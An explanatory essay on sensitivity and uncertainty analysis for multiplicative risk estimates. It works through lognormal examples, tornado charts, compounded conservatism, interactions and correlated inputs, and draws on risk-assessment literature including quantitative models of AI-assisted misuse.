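# Sensitivity analysis for joint uncertainty in multiplicative risk estimates

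## Risk estimates built as products

Many risk estimates are products of other estimates. To estimate how much harm a type of attack or accident does in a year, an analyst multiplies estimates of how often something triggers it, how likely each trigger is to lead to harm, and how large the harm is when it occurs. A model that multiplies its inputs is called multiplicative, and the inputs are its factors. Analysts rarely know the factors well. An expert who estimates that ten groups are willing to attempt some crime may have no good argument against a colleague's estimate of fifty.

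Sensitivity analysis is the study of how the uncertainty in a model's output divides among its inputs. Uncertainty analysis measures how uncertain the output is without attributing that uncertainty to any source. A funder can use a sensitivity analysis of a risk estimate to find which factor most needs research, and a decision-maker can use an uncertainty analysis to judge how far the true risk may lie from the reported estimate. In their 2019 review, *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues complain that modellers often run an uncertainty analysis and call it a sensitivity analysis, especially in economics and finance. They recommend doing the uncertainty analysis first, because analysts must estimate the uncertainty before they can divide it among the inputs. They also point out that neither analysis explores an assumption that the analyst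 never varies.

### From scenarios to products

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, gives an often-used definition of risk as the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its consequences. If the probability is per year and the damage is in euros, the product is the expected damage in euros per year.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) supports splitting risk into a product of factors by citing a classic paper on nuclear-era risk analysis, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981). Kaplan and Garrick did not invent the product, however, and they disliked it as a definition of risk. They describe a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario becomes a triplet of description, probability and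 damage, and the risk is the entire set of triplets. Multiplying each scenario's probability by its damage and adding the results reduces the set to its average. A 20% yearly chance of losing $50 million and a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of losing $1 trillion then both come to $10 million a year. Kaplan and Garrick call the definition misleading for this reason and prefer a curve that gives the probability of reaching or exceeding each level of damage.

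Their objection is sound against treating the product as a full description of a risk. It does not apply to using the product to calculate expected harm, which is still the natural figure to compare with, say, the yearly cost of a safeguard. Multiplying attempts per year by successes per attempt and by dollars of damage per success gives dollars of damage per year. The formula is exact as long as each factor is an average over the right group. Damage, for instance, must be averaged over successful attempts, not over all attempts.

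Analysts build risk estimates as products because they often cannot measure the whole risk directly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) had data from about 50 American commercial reactors, none of which had ever had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity, so it had to estimate the risk from its parts. For a large release to occur, the fuel had to overheat and melt, and the systems that remove and contain radioactivity had to fail as well.

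When an outcome needs every step in a chain, its probability is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₖ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ given S₁) × … × P(Sₖ given all earlier steps)

Each probability after the first must be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Suppose half of all burglars can beat a certain alarm and half can open a certain safe. If 90% of those who can beat the alarm can also open the safe, then 45% of burglars can do both. Multiplying the two overall rates would give 25%, which is too low.

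Murray and colleagues at SaferAI build models of this kind for crimes that language models might assist. Their larger aim is to estimate uplift, the change in risk when actors have access to an AI system. They multiply four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success, and the damage per success. The probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities of each step, assuming the earlier steps succeeded. In a ransomware scenario aimed at smaller businesses, the team's estimates include 50% for running code on the victim's machines, 70% for gaining administrator rights and 90% for collecting files worth extorting money over. Those three steps alone reduce the chance of success to about 32%. Twelve steps at 68% each would reduce it to about 1%.

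The rule applies only to necessary steps. If an attacker has independent alternative routes, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual chances of failure. Two such routes that each work 30% of the time therefore give a 51% chance that at least one works. Omitting a workable route makes the attack look harder than it is. Murray and colleagues concede that this is a drawback of dividing an attack into narrow steps. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with test results, but an expert who judges a broad step as a whole may allow for routes that nobody wrote down.

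### Ignorance and chance

A risk figure can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about a fixed quantity, such as the share of attempts that succeed under present conditions. Chance variation is the difference between outcomes under the same conditions.

Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of a long run of trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. Someone about to toss a coin 10,000 times does not know what share of the tosses will come up heads, but can draw a curve over the possible shares to express what they believe. The curve is a probability distribution over a frequency, and its mean is the right probability of heads on the next toss.

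An attack's success rate is a frequency, and an expert's range for that rate reflects the expert's beliefs about it. Better evidence can narrow the range, but it can't be used to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed.

The intervals that Murray and colleagues collect from experts describe epistemic uncertainty. They carry these through the model by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing many random sets of inputs and computing the output for each. Each draw picks possible values for the parameters but leaves out chance variation in a particular year. They mention a nested version, with an outer loop for ignorance and an inner loop for chance, but defer it for simplicity. The team expects the simpler method to underestimate total risk where a few events cause most of the damage, because an expert's range for average damage gives little information about the worst single attack.

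### The running example

An invented model with the same four factors is enough to show how all this works in numbers:

H = N × A × p × D

Here H is annual harm, N is the number of actors, A is the number of attempts per actor per year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage per success. The medians, which the true values are equally likely to be above or below, are 10 actors, 2 attempts per actor per year, a 1% chance of success, and $50 million in damage per success.

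H is a long-run average under fixed conditions. If all four medians were exactly right, the actors would make 20 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and about 82% of years would pass without a success. A year with one success would cost $50 million on average. The product, $10 million, is the average over all years, including those without a success. The model describes epistemic uncertainty, which here means uncertainty about the value of the long-run average.

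Each factor has a 90% interval from one fifth of its median to five times its median, with a 5% chance that the true value lies below the interval and a 5% chance that it lies above. The intervals are 2 to 50 actors, 0.4 to 10 attempts, a success rate of 0.2% to 5%, and damage of $10 million to $250 million. Ranges this wide are reasonable for rare events. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, estimated the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at factors of about 1/5 and 5. The model also treats the factors as independent, so learning one gives no reason to revise the others. This assumption fails when errors in the inputs are correlated.

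Each factor is lognormally distributed, which means that its natural logarithm follows a normal distribution. A lognormal quantity is always positive, and its uncertainty is symmetrical in ratios, so an estimate is as likely to be five times too high as five times too low. This suits experts who can state their uncertainty more honestly as "within a factor of five" than as "plus or minus eight". The standard deviation of the logarithm, or log standard deviation, measures the proportional uncertainty. The upper end of a 90% interval on a normal curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. That distance is ln 5 on the log scale, so each factor has a log standard deviation of ln 5 / 1.645 = 0.978.

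The lognormal is an approximation for p, since no probability can exceed 1. With these numbers, it gives p only about a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 1, which is small enough to ignore. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting their probabilities with beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1.

### Adding logarithms

Kaplan (1981), in *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations*, argued that analysts should replace uncertain numbers with probability distributions, and ordinary arithmetic with the matching operations on distributions. For most models that takes numerical work. A product of independent lognormal factors has an exact answer, because logarithms turn the product into a sum:

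ln H = ln N + ln A + ln p + ln D

The four terms on the right are independent and normal, so their sum is normal too. Its mean is the sum of their means, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of their variances. Each factor contributes 0.978² = 0.957, so the log variance of H is four times that, or 3.83. The log standard deviation of H is therefore 1.96, twice that of a single factor. It would be four times as large only if all four factors were always wrong in the same direction, because independent errors partly cancel. The 90% interval for H runs from $0.4 million to $250 million, far wider than the swing from any single factor.

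For these lognormal factors, the median of H is the product of the medians, $10 million. The distribution of ln H is normal and therefore symmetrical, so ln H is equally likely to fall above or below its mean, which is ln 10 + ln 2 + ln 0.01 + ln 50,000,000 = ln 10,000,000. Taking exponentials keeps values in the same order, so H is equally likely to fall above or below $10 million.

Multiplying the medians of independent factors does not always give the median of their product. If two independent factors each equal 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, each has a median of 1. Their product equals 1 only 36% of the time, so its median is 0.

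Means behave better. For independent factors the mean of the product is the product of the means, whatever the shapes of the distributions, provided the means exist:

E(H) = E(N) × E(A) × E(p) × E(D)

This is because, under independence, the average of one factor is the same whatever values the others take, so it can be factored out as a constant. In the two-factor example above, each mean is 0.6, and the mean of the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

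Applying the rule to the running example requires the mean of each lognormal factor. A lognormal factor with median m and log standard deviation σ has mean m × exp(σ²/2). This formula comes from averaging eˣ over a normal curve with centre ln m and standard deviation σ. Multiplying the curve by eˣ shifts it to the right by σ² and scales it by m × exp(σ²/2). The area under the shifted curve is still 1 before scaling, so the scale factor is the average. With σ = 0.978, each factor's mean is 1.61 times its median. The four ratios multiply to 6.8, so the mean of H is about $68 million.

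The gap between the median of $10 million and the mean of $68 million comes from the long upper tail. H is as likely to be above 25 times its median as below one twenty-fifth of it, but the first adds more than $240 million and the second subtracts less than $10 million. The mean is also far from typical, since H has only about a 16% chance of exceeding it.

### What a "best guess" is

A third candidate for the best guess is the mode, the value at which the distribution's curve peaks. For a lognormal factor, the mode is m × exp(−σ²), here 0.38 times the median. The modes of independent lognormals also multiply to the mode of their product, though this does not hold for distributions in general. All three columns below therefore describe the same model consistently.

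| | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors, N | 3.8 | 10 | 16.1 |
| Attempts per actor per year, A | 0.77 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Chance of success, p | 0.38% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Damage per success, D | $19 million | $50 million | $81 million |
| Annual harm, H | $0.22 million | $10 million | $68 million |

When a report gives four best guesses without saying whether they are means, medians or modes, the expected harm is ambiguous. Suppose an expert offers 10 actors, 2 attempts, 1% and $50 million, each with a log standard deviation of 0.978. Expected annual harm is $10 million if those figures are means, $68 million if they are medians, and about $3.1 billion if they are modes. An expert who names "the most likely value" may well be giving a mode, while one who picks a value that the true figure is equally likely to fall above or below is giving a median.

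Murray and colleagues ask their experts for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, which they treat as a mode. They then fit a distribution around the mode so that the longer tail still affects the estimate. For quantities without natural upper limits, they use the PERT distribution, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6 for a minimum a, a mode m and a maximum b. With a minimum of $10 million, a mode of $50 million and a maximum of $250 million, the mean damage is about $77 million, whereas multiplying the modes directly would use $50 million.

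The mean is also the probability to use when betting on a single event. By Kaplan and Garrick's argument about the coin, someone who holds the beliefs in the table should give the next attempt a 1.6% chance of succeeding, even though they think there is a 50% chance that the true success rate is below 1%.

If the four factors are independent, the expected harm is the product of their means, so an analyst who has the means can calculate it without a simulation. In that case, accounting for all the uncertainties together changes the spread of H, including the chance of very large harm, but leaves the expected value at $68 million.

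## Changing one input at a time

A common way to test a risk estimate is one-at-a-time analysis, which changes a single input while all the others stay at their baseline values. The baseline is usually the set of best guesses. In the running example it is the four medians, which give annual harm of $10 million. The analyst then moves each factor down to its 5th percentile and up to its 95th. Changing the number of actors from 10 to 2 lowers harm to $2 million, and changing it to 50 raises harm to $50 million. The other three factors have intervals of the same proportional width, so they give the same two figures. The analysis takes nine calculations, one for the baseline and two for each factor.

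Analysts often present the results as a tornado chart, which has one horizontal bar per input, running from the lowest output that the input produces to the highest. The longest bar goes at the top and the shortest at the bottom, hence the funnel shape. The running example makes a dull tornado, with four equal bars. Suppose instead that the experts have the same medians in mind but know the number of actors to within a factor of 2, the attempts to within 3, the chance of success to within 5 and the damage to within 10. The bars would then be:

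| Factor changed | Harm at its 5th percentile | Harm at its 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Damage per success | $1 million | $100 million |
| Chance of success | $2 million | $50 million |
| Attempts per actor | $3.3 million | $30 million |
| Actors | $5 million | $20 million |

A reader of this chart would want better evidence about damage first, which is the right choice when the factors are independent. Because every factor enters the product in the same way, their order in the chart depends only on the widths of the experts' intervals.

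### Derivatives and elasticities

Some analysts use derivatives instead, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. At the medians of the running example, one more actor adds $1 million a year, one more attempt per actor adds $5 million, and one more percentage point of success adds $10 million. These figures depend on the units, so they don't show that the chance of success matters most. If attempts are counted per month instead of per year, one more attempt per actor adds $60 million a year.

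An elasticity avoids the problem by comparing percentages. It is the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in the input, or the derivative multiplied by the input and divided by the output. For the number of actors:

elasticity of H with respect to N = (A × p × D) × N / (N × A × p × D) = 1

The same cancellation applies to the other three factors, whatever their values. A 1% increase in the number of actors raises harm by 1%, as does a 1% increase in damage per success. Elasticities therefore cannot rank the factors of a pure product, because they all equal 1.

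The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers a partial remedy in its guidance for Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001) defines a "sensitivity ratio", another name for the elasticity, and a "sensitivity score", which weights the ratio by the input's variance, range or similar measure of spread. In a pure product the ratio is always 1, so the score equals the weight and ranks the factors by how uncertain they are, as the tornado chart does.

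Elasticities do help when part of a model is not a product. Take the earlier case of an attacker with two independent 30% routes. Raising one route's chance by 1%, from 30% to 30.3%, raises the combined chance from 51% to 51.21%, a relative increase of 0.41%. Each route has an elasticity of 0.41, while a step that every attack must pass through has an elasticity of 1. A defender who can cut the success rate of either one route or the shared step by 10% should choose the shared step.

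### The joint range

Suppose a regulator will require a safeguard if annual harm has more than a 5% chance of exceeding $100 million. No bar in the running example's tornado chart goes beyond $50 million, so an analyst could truthfully report that no single factor, moved to its 95th percentile, reaches the threshold. But when one estimate is wrong, the other three may be wrong too. Harm would pass $100 million with 18 actors instead of 10, 3.6 attempts each instead of 2, a success rate of 1.8% instead of 1%, and damage of $89 million instead of $50 million. Each of those values is only at about the 72nd percentile of its distribution, so none would surprise the experts.

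The threshold is ten times the median of H, or ln 10 / 1.96 = 1.18 standard deviations above the median on the log scale. H has about a 12% chance of exceeding it. If only one factor were uncertain, with a log standard deviation of 0.978, the chance would be less than 1%. The 95th percentile of H is $250 million, five times the value at the end of the longest bar.

Saltelli and colleagues came across papers that ran a one-at-a-time analysis and reported the lowest and highest results as the uncertainty in the model's prediction. In the running example, that range would be $2 million to $50 million. Although each bar uses a 90% interval for its factor, the true value of H has a 41% chance of lying outside this range.

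### Compounded conservatism

A cautious analyst may instead give every factor a pessimistic value at once. With all four at their 95th percentiles, the running example gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × $10 million = $6.25 billion. H has only about a one-in-2,000 chance of exceeding this value, which makes it far more extreme than a 95% upper bound, even though each input is set at its own 95% bound.

| Factors at their 95th percentile, others at their medians | Annual harm | Chance that H is higher |
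|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | 50% |
| One | $50 million | 21% |
| Two | $250 million | 5% |
| Three | $1.25 billion | 0.7% |
| Four | $6.25 billion | 0.05% |

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, uses that name for the effect. If an analyst puts the same upper percentile of several independent inputs into a multiplicative model, the result is a higher percentile of the risk. The size of the gap depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen. For lognormal inputs, a short formula covers all three. Let z be the number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve to the chosen percentile (1.645 for the 95th), and let σ₁ to σₙ be the log standard deviations of the inputs. The result then lies z′ standard deviations above the middle of the output's distribution, where

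z′ = z × (σ₁ + … + σₙ) / √(σ₁² + … + σₙ²)

With n equally uncertain inputs, the fraction is √n. In the running example it is 2, so z′ is 3.29, which corresponds to the 99.95th percentile. Conversely, setting each factor to about its 79th percentile, or 2.24 times its median, gives the 95th percentile of H.

Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared two ways to express the excess. One is the percentile that the pessimistic estimate reaches. The other is the ratio of that estimate to the true value at the intended percentile, which here is $6.25 billion / $250 million = 25. Cullen examined simple lognormal products and five simulation studies from the literature, and found that conservatism compounded dramatically in some cases and much less in others. A single dominant uncertainty can make the effect small. If experts know one input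 to within a factor of 5 and the other three to within a factor of 1.2, the pessimistic estimate is 8.6 times the median and the true 95th percentile is 5.2 times the median, so the ratio is only 1.7.

The Massachusetts DEP discussion paper *Conservatism & Uncertainty in Risk Assessment* (1992) listed the compounding of cautious assumptions among the common criticisms of risk assessment, along with inflexible methods and unrealistic results. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, criticized the EPA for it. The agency had decided how much cancer risk could remain after a clean-up, and that no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should face a higher risk. Burmaster and Harris argued that its guidance told assessors to combine cautious assumptions in a way that went well beyond the agency's own definition of "reasonable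 maximum exposure", so clean-ups would protect people far more than the stated policy required.

The article is an opinion piece from two consultancies. Some of the percentiles in this dispute describe differences between people rather than uncertainty about a fixed quantity, but the arithmetic is the same either way. A regulator may well want a large safety margin, but nobody can debate a margin that comes from multiplying four separate cautious assumptions. An all-pessimistic estimate is useful for dismissing small risks. If even $6.25 billion a year were tolerable, the regulator could stop there. Otherwise, the regulator can't tell from that figure alone whether the risk is serious.

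### Interaction depends on the scale

In the table above, each further factor adds more harm than the one before ($40 million, $200 million, $1 billion, then $5 billion). This happens because the inputs interact, meaning that the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others. Saltelli and colleagues use an equivalent test, which checks whether the effect of changing two inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects. Going from 10 actors to 50 adds $40 million, and so does going from 2 attempts to 10. Doing both adds $240 million, of which $160 million comes from the interaction.

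When all four factors rise from their medians to their 95th percentiles, harm grows by $6.24 billion. The four separate effects add up to $160 million, less than 3% of that increase. The rest comes from interactions between the factors, which a one-at-a-time analysis starting from the medians does not measure.

A model with more than 30 inputs has over a billion possible effects, too many to estimate separately. *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) shows that two one-at-a-time analyses are enough to find each input's total contribution through interactions. The first starts with all inputs low and raises each one alone, and the second starts with all inputs high and lowers each one alone. In the running example, with the medians as the low point, raising one factor adds $40 million. From the high point of $6.25 billion, returning one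 factor to its median takes away $5 billion. The difference of $4.96 billion comes from that factor's interactions with the others. The $5 billion totals for the four factors add up to more than the whole change between the low and high points, because each interaction is counted once for every factor involved.

The manuscript applies the method to a model of core damage at a nuclear reactor after a large loss of coolant. Interactions among the inputs governed the model's response, and including them changed the ranking of the inputs considerably. The method is sure to detect interactions only if raising an input always increases the output or always decreases it. Otherwise, positive and negative effects can cancel out.

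For a pure product, though, this interaction disappears when the analyst takes logarithms. Multiplying the number of actors by five adds ln 5 = 1.61 to ln H, whatever the values of the other factors. Two fivefold increases add 3.22 and four add 6.44. The interaction in dollars therefore comes from multiplying the inputs and is not a finding about crime or reactors. A claim that inputs "interact strongly" means little unless the analyst names the scale.

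The right scale depends on what the analyst wants to calculate. An analyst can calculate percentile ranges in logarithms and convert them back to dollars. But converting the mean of ln H back to dollars gives the median harm of $10 million, not the mean of $68 million. An analyst who wants to compare expected harm with the cost of a safeguard therefore has to work in dollars, where the inputs interact.

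Interaction also differs from dependence, which is a property of the inputs. The running example treats the number of actors and the attempts per actor as independent, but they still interact when the estimate is expressed in dollars.

### The argument from geometry

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric proof that one-at-a-time analysis is inefficient. If a model has three inputs and each input's range is rescaled to a length of 1, every combination of values is a point in a cube, with the baseline at the centre. Changing one input at a time moves the point from the centre towards the middle of a face, never towards a corner, so all the tested points lie inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube. That sphere fills 52% of the cube. The equivalent share is 31% with four inputs and 0.25% with ten, so with many inputs the analysis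 leaves most of the input space untested.

*Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a paper on a battery model, calls the 0.25% figure a very generous upper bound, because the analyst explores only a few lines that cross at the centre of the sphere rather than all of it.

The geometry is correct, but volume is a poor measure of what an analyst has learned, since even ten thousand random points have no volume. One-at-a-time analysis is adequate if the outputs at the tested points are enough to work out the outputs elsewhere. Saltelli and colleagues accept that this is so for a linear model. They do not make the same exception for products, but a product is linear in logarithms and just as predictable. The analyst can find the output for any combination of changes by multiplying the baseline output by the ratio that each of those changes produced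 on its own. Eleven calculations for a ten-factor product (one baseline and ten upward changes) therefore give the output for all 1,024 combinations of baseline and high values.

The argument is much stronger when the analyst does not know the formula or when the output can jump. Saltelli's short article *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016) gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs. Something similar could happen in a misuse model. Suppose defenders can investigate 100 attempts a year, and attacks succeed far more often when there are more than 100. The baseline is 20 attempts. Raising either the number of actors or the attempts per actor to its 95th percentile gives exactly 100, so a one-at-a-time analysis never passes the limit. Raising both gives 500. If the two inputs are independent, the total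 has about a 12% chance of exceeding 100.

Varying several inputs together would reveal this jump only if the model included it. In the plain product N × A × p × D, no combination of values produces an overloaded defence. Wider exploration can reveal surprises in a complicated model, but not effects that the modeller left out.

Probability is a better reason than volume to look away from the centre. Each input has an even chance of falling outside the middle half of its distribution. With four independent inputs, the chance that at least two do so is 69%, and with ten it is 99%. It is therefore unusual for only one input to be far from its best guess, but a one-at-a-time analysis covers only those cases.

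### What published studies do

Saltelli and colleagues tried to measure how common the practice is. They found about 6,000 journal articles from 2012 to 2017 on sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty, and took the 20 most cited in each of 19 fields. Some articles appeared in several fields, and the team read 324 in all. They discarded 44, mostly because these contained no relevant analysis or varied only one input. Of the remaining 280, 34% used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis and 41% used global methods, which vary inputs together or repeat the single changes from many starting points. The other 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. According to the abstract, 42% of the papers fail to explore the input space properly, which is more than the 34% that used one-at-a-time analysis.

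Global methods appeared in more than 70% of the papers in immunology and microbiology, but in only about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology. In medicine and in economics and finance, papers often paired a joint simulation of the uncertainty with a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, which medical papers tended to present as a tornado chart. The joint simulations had already produced the data needed to rank the inputs jointly, and a simple scatterplot of the output against each input would have been a start.

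Saltelli's article in UABDivulga gives a much worse figure, saying that about 96% of sensitivity analyses published in 2014 did not vary their inputs together. That figure comes from an earlier study that searched the text of papers for the names of global methods. The 2019 survey calls this approach rougher and says it probably undercounts global analyses, because mislabelled uncertainty analyses swell the total and a paper with a simple global method may not mention any of the names. The survey's reading of 280 papers is better evidence, although it covers only influential work up to 2017. The survey team expected ordinary papers to be no better than the most cited ones.

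Neither count measures how often the papers' conclusions were wrong. The survey classified at least 61% of the models as nonlinear and only 7% as linear, and it treated one-at-a-time analysis as invalid for any model that is not linear. That rule counts an analysis as invalid even if it uses a tornado chart to rank the factors of a product correctly, so the word "false" in the survey's title overstates the evidence. The survey does establish that about a third of influential papers used a method that cannot detect interactions, and that most of them did not show that their models had none.

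### What the method is good for

One-at-a-time analysis remains in use partly because it takes little computation and is easy to interpret. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) notes that if the output changes when the analyst alters a single input, that input must be responsible, and that small departures from a working baseline are less likely to crash a complicated model. Saltelli and colleagues argue that a crash is useful because it reveals an error, and that a global analysis rarely runs without finding one. For a product in a spreadsheet, single changes are the better check. Doubling any factor should double the harm, so if doubling the attempts leaves the total unchanged or quadruples it, the analyst knows which cell to inspect. The textbook chapter *Sensitivity Analysis* recommends the method as a preliminary step that takes little computation and should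 be followed by other methods.

Saltelli and colleagues, drawing on the econometrician Edward Leamer, also mention a less respectable reason for changing one input at a time. A joint analysis may produce a range wider than the client wants to see. A range of $2 million to $50 million sounds like a finding, but the correct 90% interval for the running example is $0.4 million to $250 million, which sounds like an admission of ignorance.

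An analyst who already has a tornado chart can often calculate the joint range from it. Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, describes products of lognormal quantities as ubiquitous in risk assessment and gives exact formulas that need only a desk calculator. Let r be the ratio of each factor's 95th percentile to its median. For independent lognormal factors, the corresponding ratio R for the product follows from a root sum of squares:

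ln R = √((ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + … + (ln rₙ)²)

This again adds the log variances, with each log standard deviation multiplied by 1.645. In the running example, every r is 5, so ln R is √4 × ln 5 and R is 5² = 25, which matches the joint interval exactly. For the unequal tornado chart with ratios of 2, 3, 5 and 10, R is about 22. The 95th percentile of harm is then $221 million, more than twice the end of the longest bar. This calculation uses only information already in the bars, so it is a mistake to stop before combining them.

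The ratios must be converted to logarithms before they are combined. Compilers of greenhouse gas inventories use a similar rule from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but with percentages, to combine the uncertainties in an activity, such as fuel burned, and its emission factor. If each is uncertain by 10%, their product is uncertain by about 14%. This approximation is accurate only for small uncertainties. In the running example, the upper swing of each factor is 400%, so the percentage rule gives a joint swing of 800% and an upper end of $90 million, whereas using logarithms gives $250 million. The GHG Institute's training material warns that the percentage rule assumes normal distributions and cannot easily handle correlations. The IPCC's 2019 guidance on uncertainties covers large and asymmetric ones in a separate section.

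The calculation can fail even in logarithms, for example when a probability is near 1 and has little room to rise. If the median chance of success were 50% instead of 1%, multiplying it by five would give 250%, and a lognormal distribution with the same log standard deviation would put 24% of its weight on values above 1. The analyst then needs a distribution that stops at 1 and, usually, a simulation.

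A tornado chart can be useless when the inputs are far from lognormal. Suppose each of the four factors has a 96% chance of equalling its median and a 4% chance of being 100 times larger. Each factor's 5th and 95th percentiles both equal its median, so every bar has zero length and the root sum of squares is also zero. Yet there is a 15% chance that at least one factor takes the high value, which makes the 95th percentile of harm $1 billion. The log variances of independent factors still add, but the analyst cannot calculate them from two percentiles or use the factor 1.645 to convert their sum into a range.

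The calculation does not hold if the factors are dependent, even when each one is exactly lognormal. If a single misjudgement shifted all four estimates in the same direction and by the same proportion, no errors would cancel, and the true 95th percentile would be $6.25 billion.

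## When the inputs are wrong together

A mistake about one factor often comes with mistakes about the others. An analyst who overestimates the threat from criminals in a misuse model may expect too many of them, too many attempts from each and too high a success rate. Treating those errors as unrelated lets them partly cancel in the calculation, which makes the range too narrow. If the errors tend to go in opposite directions, the same assumption makes the range too wide.

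### Dependence and interaction

Two inputs are dependent if learning the value of one changes what an analyst should believe about the other. Dependence and interaction can each occur without the other. If a player rolls two ordinary dice and scores their product, the dice are independent but they interact, because an extra point on one die adds six points to the score when the other shows a six and only one point when it shows a one. If the dice are rigged to match on every roll and the player scores their sum, they are completely dependent but do not interact, because an extra point on either die adds one point whatever the other shows.

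Rigging two dice to always match leaves their average sum at 7 but doubles the sum's variance, because a high roll can no longer offset a low one. It also raises their average product from 12.25 to 15.17. Dependence affects both the expected value and the spread of a product, but only the spread of a sum.

The size of that effect is the covariance, which is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

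Cov(X, Y) = E[(X − E(X)) × (Y − E(Y))] = E(XY) − E(X)E(Y) − E(X)E(Y) + E(X)E(Y)

The last two terms cancel, which leaves a formula for the mean of a product:

E(XY) = E(X)E(Y) + Cov(X, Y)

Each die has a mean of 3.5. When the dice always match, their covariance is the variance of a single die, 2.92, so the mean of their product is 3.5² + 2.92 = 15.17. Independent inputs have a covariance of zero, so the formula reduces to the earlier rule of multiplying the means.

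### The running example with correlated factors

Covariance depends on the units of measurement. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. For lognormal factors, it is easiest to work with the correlations between their logarithms, because ln H is a sum. Squaring the deviation of a sum produces the two squared deviations and twice their product, so:

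Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y)

With four logarithms there are four variances and six pairs. If every factor has the same log standard deviation σ, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then:

Var(ln H) = 4σ² + 12ρσ²

With ρ = 0.3, the variance of ln H is 3.83 + 3.45 = 7.28, and its standard deviation is 2.70 instead of 1.96. If the logarithms are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them is normal, then ln H is still normal with the same median. The median of H therefore stays at $10 million whatever the correlation, but its mean and upper percentiles change substantially.

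| Log correlation of each pair | Mean of H | 95th percentile of H | Chance that H exceeds $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | $22 million | $77 million | 3% |
| 0 | $68 million | $250 million | 12% |
| 0.1 | $120 million | $393 million | 15% |
| 0.3 | $380 million | $845 million | 20% |

The mean is the most sensitive figure. At ρ = 0.3, the correlation between each pair of factors multiplies the mean by exp(0.3 × 0.957) = 1.33, and the six pairs together multiply it by 5.6. Even a correlation of 0.1, which few experts could tell from zero, nearly doubles expected harm. A regulator who requires a safeguard when the chance of exceeding $100 million is above 5% would require one in every row except the first.

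If every pair of the four factors has the same correlation, that correlation can't be lower than −1/3. When errors in the number of actors and in the success rate both tend to go in the opposite direction to errors in the attempts, they tend to go in the same direction as each other. At −1/3 the formula gives a variance of zero because the errors cancel exactly, so H is certain to be $10 million even though each factor is still uncertain by a factor of five each way.

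An expert who offers a correlation must also say whether it applies to the factors or to their logarithms. A correlation of 0.3 between the logarithms of two of these factors is a correlation of only 0.21 between the factors themselves. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) also warn in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, that one number does not determine how two quantities are related. They take two events with probabilities of 29% and 22%, which would happen together 6.4% of the time if they were independent. Setting the correlation to 0.2 raises this to 10.1% under one standard model of correlated events and to 7.0% under another. The percentiles in the table likewise depend on the logarithms being jointly normal, which the correlation alone does not guarantee.

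### A shared unknown

Inputs can be dependent because the analyst doesn't know one fact that affects them all. *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (Apostolakis and Kaplan, 1981) discusses components that have the same uncertain failure rate. If a reactor has two valves of the same make, the analyst may not know how often such valves fail, but whatever the rate is, it applies to both. Treating the two rates as independent allows one valve to have a lower failure rate than expected while the other has a higher one.

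The same mistake is easy to make with the steps of an attack. Suppose two steps require the same skill and so share an unknown success rate, which is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The mean rate is 10%, so an analyst who treats the steps as independent multiplies 0.10 by 0.10 and gets 0.01. But the probability that both succeed is 0.01² = 0.0001 if the rate is low and 0.19² = 0.0361 if it is high, which averages to 0.0181. The difference between 0.0181 and 0.01 is the variance of the unknown rate, which is also the covariance of the two steps' rates. With four such steps, the correct probability is 6.5 times what the analyst would get by assuming independence.

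The steps in this example are independent once the rate is known. Passing the first step gives an attacker no advantage in the second, but it does tell the analyst something about the rate. A success is 19 times as likely under the high rate, so the probability that the high rate is the true one rises from 50% to 95%. The analyst should then give the second step a probability of 0.181, which makes the joint probability 0.10 × 0.181 = 0.0181. Each step's probability must therefore account for what the analyst would have learned from the earlier steps, as well as for their physical effects.

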